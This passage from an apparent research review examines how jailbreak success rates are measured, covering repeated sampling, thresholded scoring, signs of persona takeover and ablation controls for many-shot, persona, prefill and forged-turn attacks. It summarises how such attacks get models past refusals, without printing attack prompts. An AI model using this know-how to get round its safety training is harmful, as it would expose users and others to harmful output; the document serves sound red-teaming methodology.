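An experimenter who sends each request 50 times, and counts it as a success if any reply is harmful, will report a much higher ASR than one who sends it once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 5% and k = 50, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, even though the model still replies safely 95% of the time.

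Published comparisons have mixed the two ways of counting. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper that reported success rates of 89% for its method and 31% for a rival. The paper's method got 392 replies per request while the rival got one, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

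The formula applies to a single request, and requests differ in difficulty. The next table shows three invented sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 5% on the first attempt.

| Set of requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every request succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Half succeed 10% of the time, half never | 5% | 33% | 50% |
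| A tenth succeed 50% of the time, the rest never | 5% | 10% | 10% |

Real requests fall between these extremes. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed the science-fiction attack five replies per request instead of one, its ASR on one model rose from 32% to 66%. If all the requests had been equally hard, the expected ASR would have been about 85%.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench requests. Each request followed the formula, so its chance of never succeeding shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, k. The average success rate over requests improved far more slowly, because the easy requests soon succeeded and a tail of very hard ones held the average down. Its negative logarithm followed a power law, ak⁻ᵇ. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, this power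 law arises if and only if the density of requests with per-attempt success probability p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception consistent with this explanation. All 159 requests eventually succeeded against it, so it had no such tail, and its ASR rose faster than a power law.

The same arithmetic weakens the evidence that the many-shot experiments give against the simple two-speaker mixture. In that mixture, the negative log-likelihood of a compliant answer eventually falls exponentially with the number of examples, whereas Anil and colleagues found a straight line on logarithmic axes, which is a power law. But an average of many exponential curves can be a power law. If each example supplied much less evidence for some questions than for others, the average could be nearly straight even though no single question's curve was. Curves for individual questions would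 show whether this happened.

Two tests that seeded no character show that repetition alone also sets a high baseline for any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B unchanged, 50 times each and with very random sampling, and reached an ASR of 83%. In an earlier study with a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Nguyen and colleagues got 50% from the same model with 100 attempts at an ordinary sampling setting, using only requests it had refused when asked once. When they read the replies informally themselves, they estimated about 42%.

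### Smooth changes that look sudden

The scoring alone can make ASR rise rapidly as the examples accumulate, even if the model changes gradually, and this rise can look like the moment when a new character takes over. Suppose a model writing a harmful reply passes ten points at which it could turn back, and continues at each with probability q. It then finishes the reply with probability q¹⁰.

| Carries on at each point | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
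| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finishes the harmful reply | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

A test with 50 requests would probably find no successes in the first two columns. Counting the best of several attempts has a similar effect. If the success rate per attempt rises from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts rises from 5% to 92%. And if the software always picks the most probable answer to a yes/no question, raising the probability of the answer that counts as a success from 49% to 51% moves the ASR from 0% to 100%.

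The calculation adapts one from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which questions claims that language models suddenly gain abilities as they get larger. On arithmetic problems, the accuracy of GPT-3 models jumped as model size increased when every digit had to be right, but the same answers improved smoothly when scored by the number of errors in each. Larger tests also showed that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the problems, did slightly better than chance.

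A finer measure doesn't always make the jump disappear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found tipping points on two sets of multiple-choice questions even when it scored the probability of the right answer.

We can expect this with seeding because equal amounts of evidence can change a probability slowly at first and then fast, as in the two-speaker example. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering the activations towards a persona added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds, so the jump came after fewer examples.

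Bigelow and colleagues also found this jump in a task that involved no persona. They showed a model sentences from financial news labelled "positive", "neutral" or "negative", with the meanings of the labels swapped. The model switched to the new meanings along a similar curve. A sudden change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a character has taken over.

### Four signs of a takeover

If a character controls what follows, its effects should reach beyond the one reply that an ASR scores. There are four places to look:

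- *Breadth* is the spread of the behaviour to topics that the seed didn't contain.
- *Duration* is how long the behaviour continues once the seeded text has gone or the conversation has moved on.
- *Resistance* is how well it survives a correction, such as a reminder of the rules or an example of a refusal.
- *Self-description* is whether the model claims to be the character when someone asks it neutrally who it is.

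An attack can score 100% without producing any of these signs, and one that thoroughly changes the speaker can score only 10% if the new speaker is unhelpful. The table shows the evidence for each family of attacks. A dash means that the experiments discussed didn't measure the sign, though others may have.

| Attack | Breadth | Duration | Resistance | Self-description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
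| Many example answers | Reached unseen harmful topics after varied examples, but not after narrow ones | — | Low where one refusal followed the request | Models claimed malign traits, but the examples had done so too |
| Assigned persona | A demon role complied with harmful requests that nobody had matched to it | Faded during ordinary tasks | Low against a reminder in ChatGPT, high in Vicuna | Could stay in character after other behaviour had drifted |
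| Prefilled opening | — | Apparently short, since testers usually had to repeat the prefill | Low once the model could reopen its turn | — |
| Forged turns and markers | An impression of spread to related details, without figures | — | High in one test that also used a persona | — |

The persona row has the most entries, but they conflict, since the demon's compliance suggests a real character and the fading suggests a weak one. Both entries for prefilling suggest weak control. The tests that questioned models about prefilled text don't fill the last cell, because the question was who had written the words, not who was speaking.

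Breadth is probably the most informative sign because it distinguishes a character from a learned pattern better than the others do, provided that the behaviour tested is of a completely different kind from the behaviour seeded.

Self-description is the easiest sign of control by a character to produce by imitation, as the yes/no questions about malign traits showed. A better test would seed the conversation with behaviour only, then ask an open question about identity in a separate copy so that the answer couldn't influence later turns in the original.

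In most measurements of duration, the seed stays in the context, so a lasting effect may only mean that the seed is still influencing the model's output. To test this, an experimenter could delete the seed after the first harmful reply and keep the rest of the conversation. But that reply would act as a new example, so a second version of the test should delete both the seed and the reply.

How much a character resists correction depends on how strong the correction is, so a single resistance figure is hard to interpret. Comparing it with the figure for a harmless habit, such as writing in capital letters, would make it easier to interpret. If one reminder stops a model from being rude about as easily as it stops a model from writing in capitals, the rude character has no more control over the model than the habit does.

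### Controls that would isolate a character

A success rate combines the effect of the speaker with the effects of everything else in the prompt. To separate them, an experimenter can take the parts away one at a time. Suppose a prompt with a hundred insults from the shop clerk makes the model rude to the next customer 70% of the time, and that three other prompts give the following invented results:

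| Text before the new customer | Rude replies |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5% |
| Harmless text of the same length | 15% |
| The same insults as a list, with no speaker | 45% |
| The same insults as the clerk's own replies | 70% |

Length then accounts for 10 points, the content of the insults for 30, and their attribution to the clerk for 25. Only the last 25 points could be an effect of character. The parts may also interact, as a persona and a fictional scenario did in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, so a full design would test more combinations.

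The control without a seed is the easiest to run, and it can change a result considerably. Nguyen and colleagues placed 20 harmful question-answer pairs before each request, a small version of many-shot jailbreaking. Under the scoring guide, the ASR on Vicuna was 44%, but the plain requests without those pairs already scored 24%. On Llama 2, both rates were zero. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the plain request the same sampling settings and number of attempts as the attack.

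A control with harmless text of equal length matters most for many-shot prompts. In these prompts, filler has sometimes worked as well as harmful examples, but only alongside a malicious instruction, so the control should contain no instructions.

Removing the speaker is difficult because a model may supply one itself, as Claude 2.0 seems to have done when the labels in its prompt changed. One solution is to present the same answers as quotations in a news report or entries in a moderation log, so that the Assistant clearly didn't write them. A prefill always has a speaker because it is part of the Assistant's turn, but an experimenter can change who it sounds like. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, six openings that all agreed to the request lowered one model's refusals from 100% to between 0% and 37%, so wording makes some difference even among openings that agree. None of the six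 was written to suggest a particular person.

Tests of forged speakers need their own control, in which the real speaker makes the same request, as in the comparison of forged and real users. Edelman and colleagues also ran a test designed to measure only impersonation. They drew the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same pool of ordinary chores, such as adding a meeting to a calendar, so there were no harmful requests for the models to refuse. Forged messages succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

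Testing a seed on a base model shows its effect without safety training. If the base model continues the seeded text about as readily as the chat model does, as happened with prefilled openings, the attack doesn't need a special way to switch off safety training. If only the chat model responds, the attack must depend on something that post-training added, such as obedience to instructions. But the comparison can't show one character displacing another, because a base model has no default Assistant to displace.
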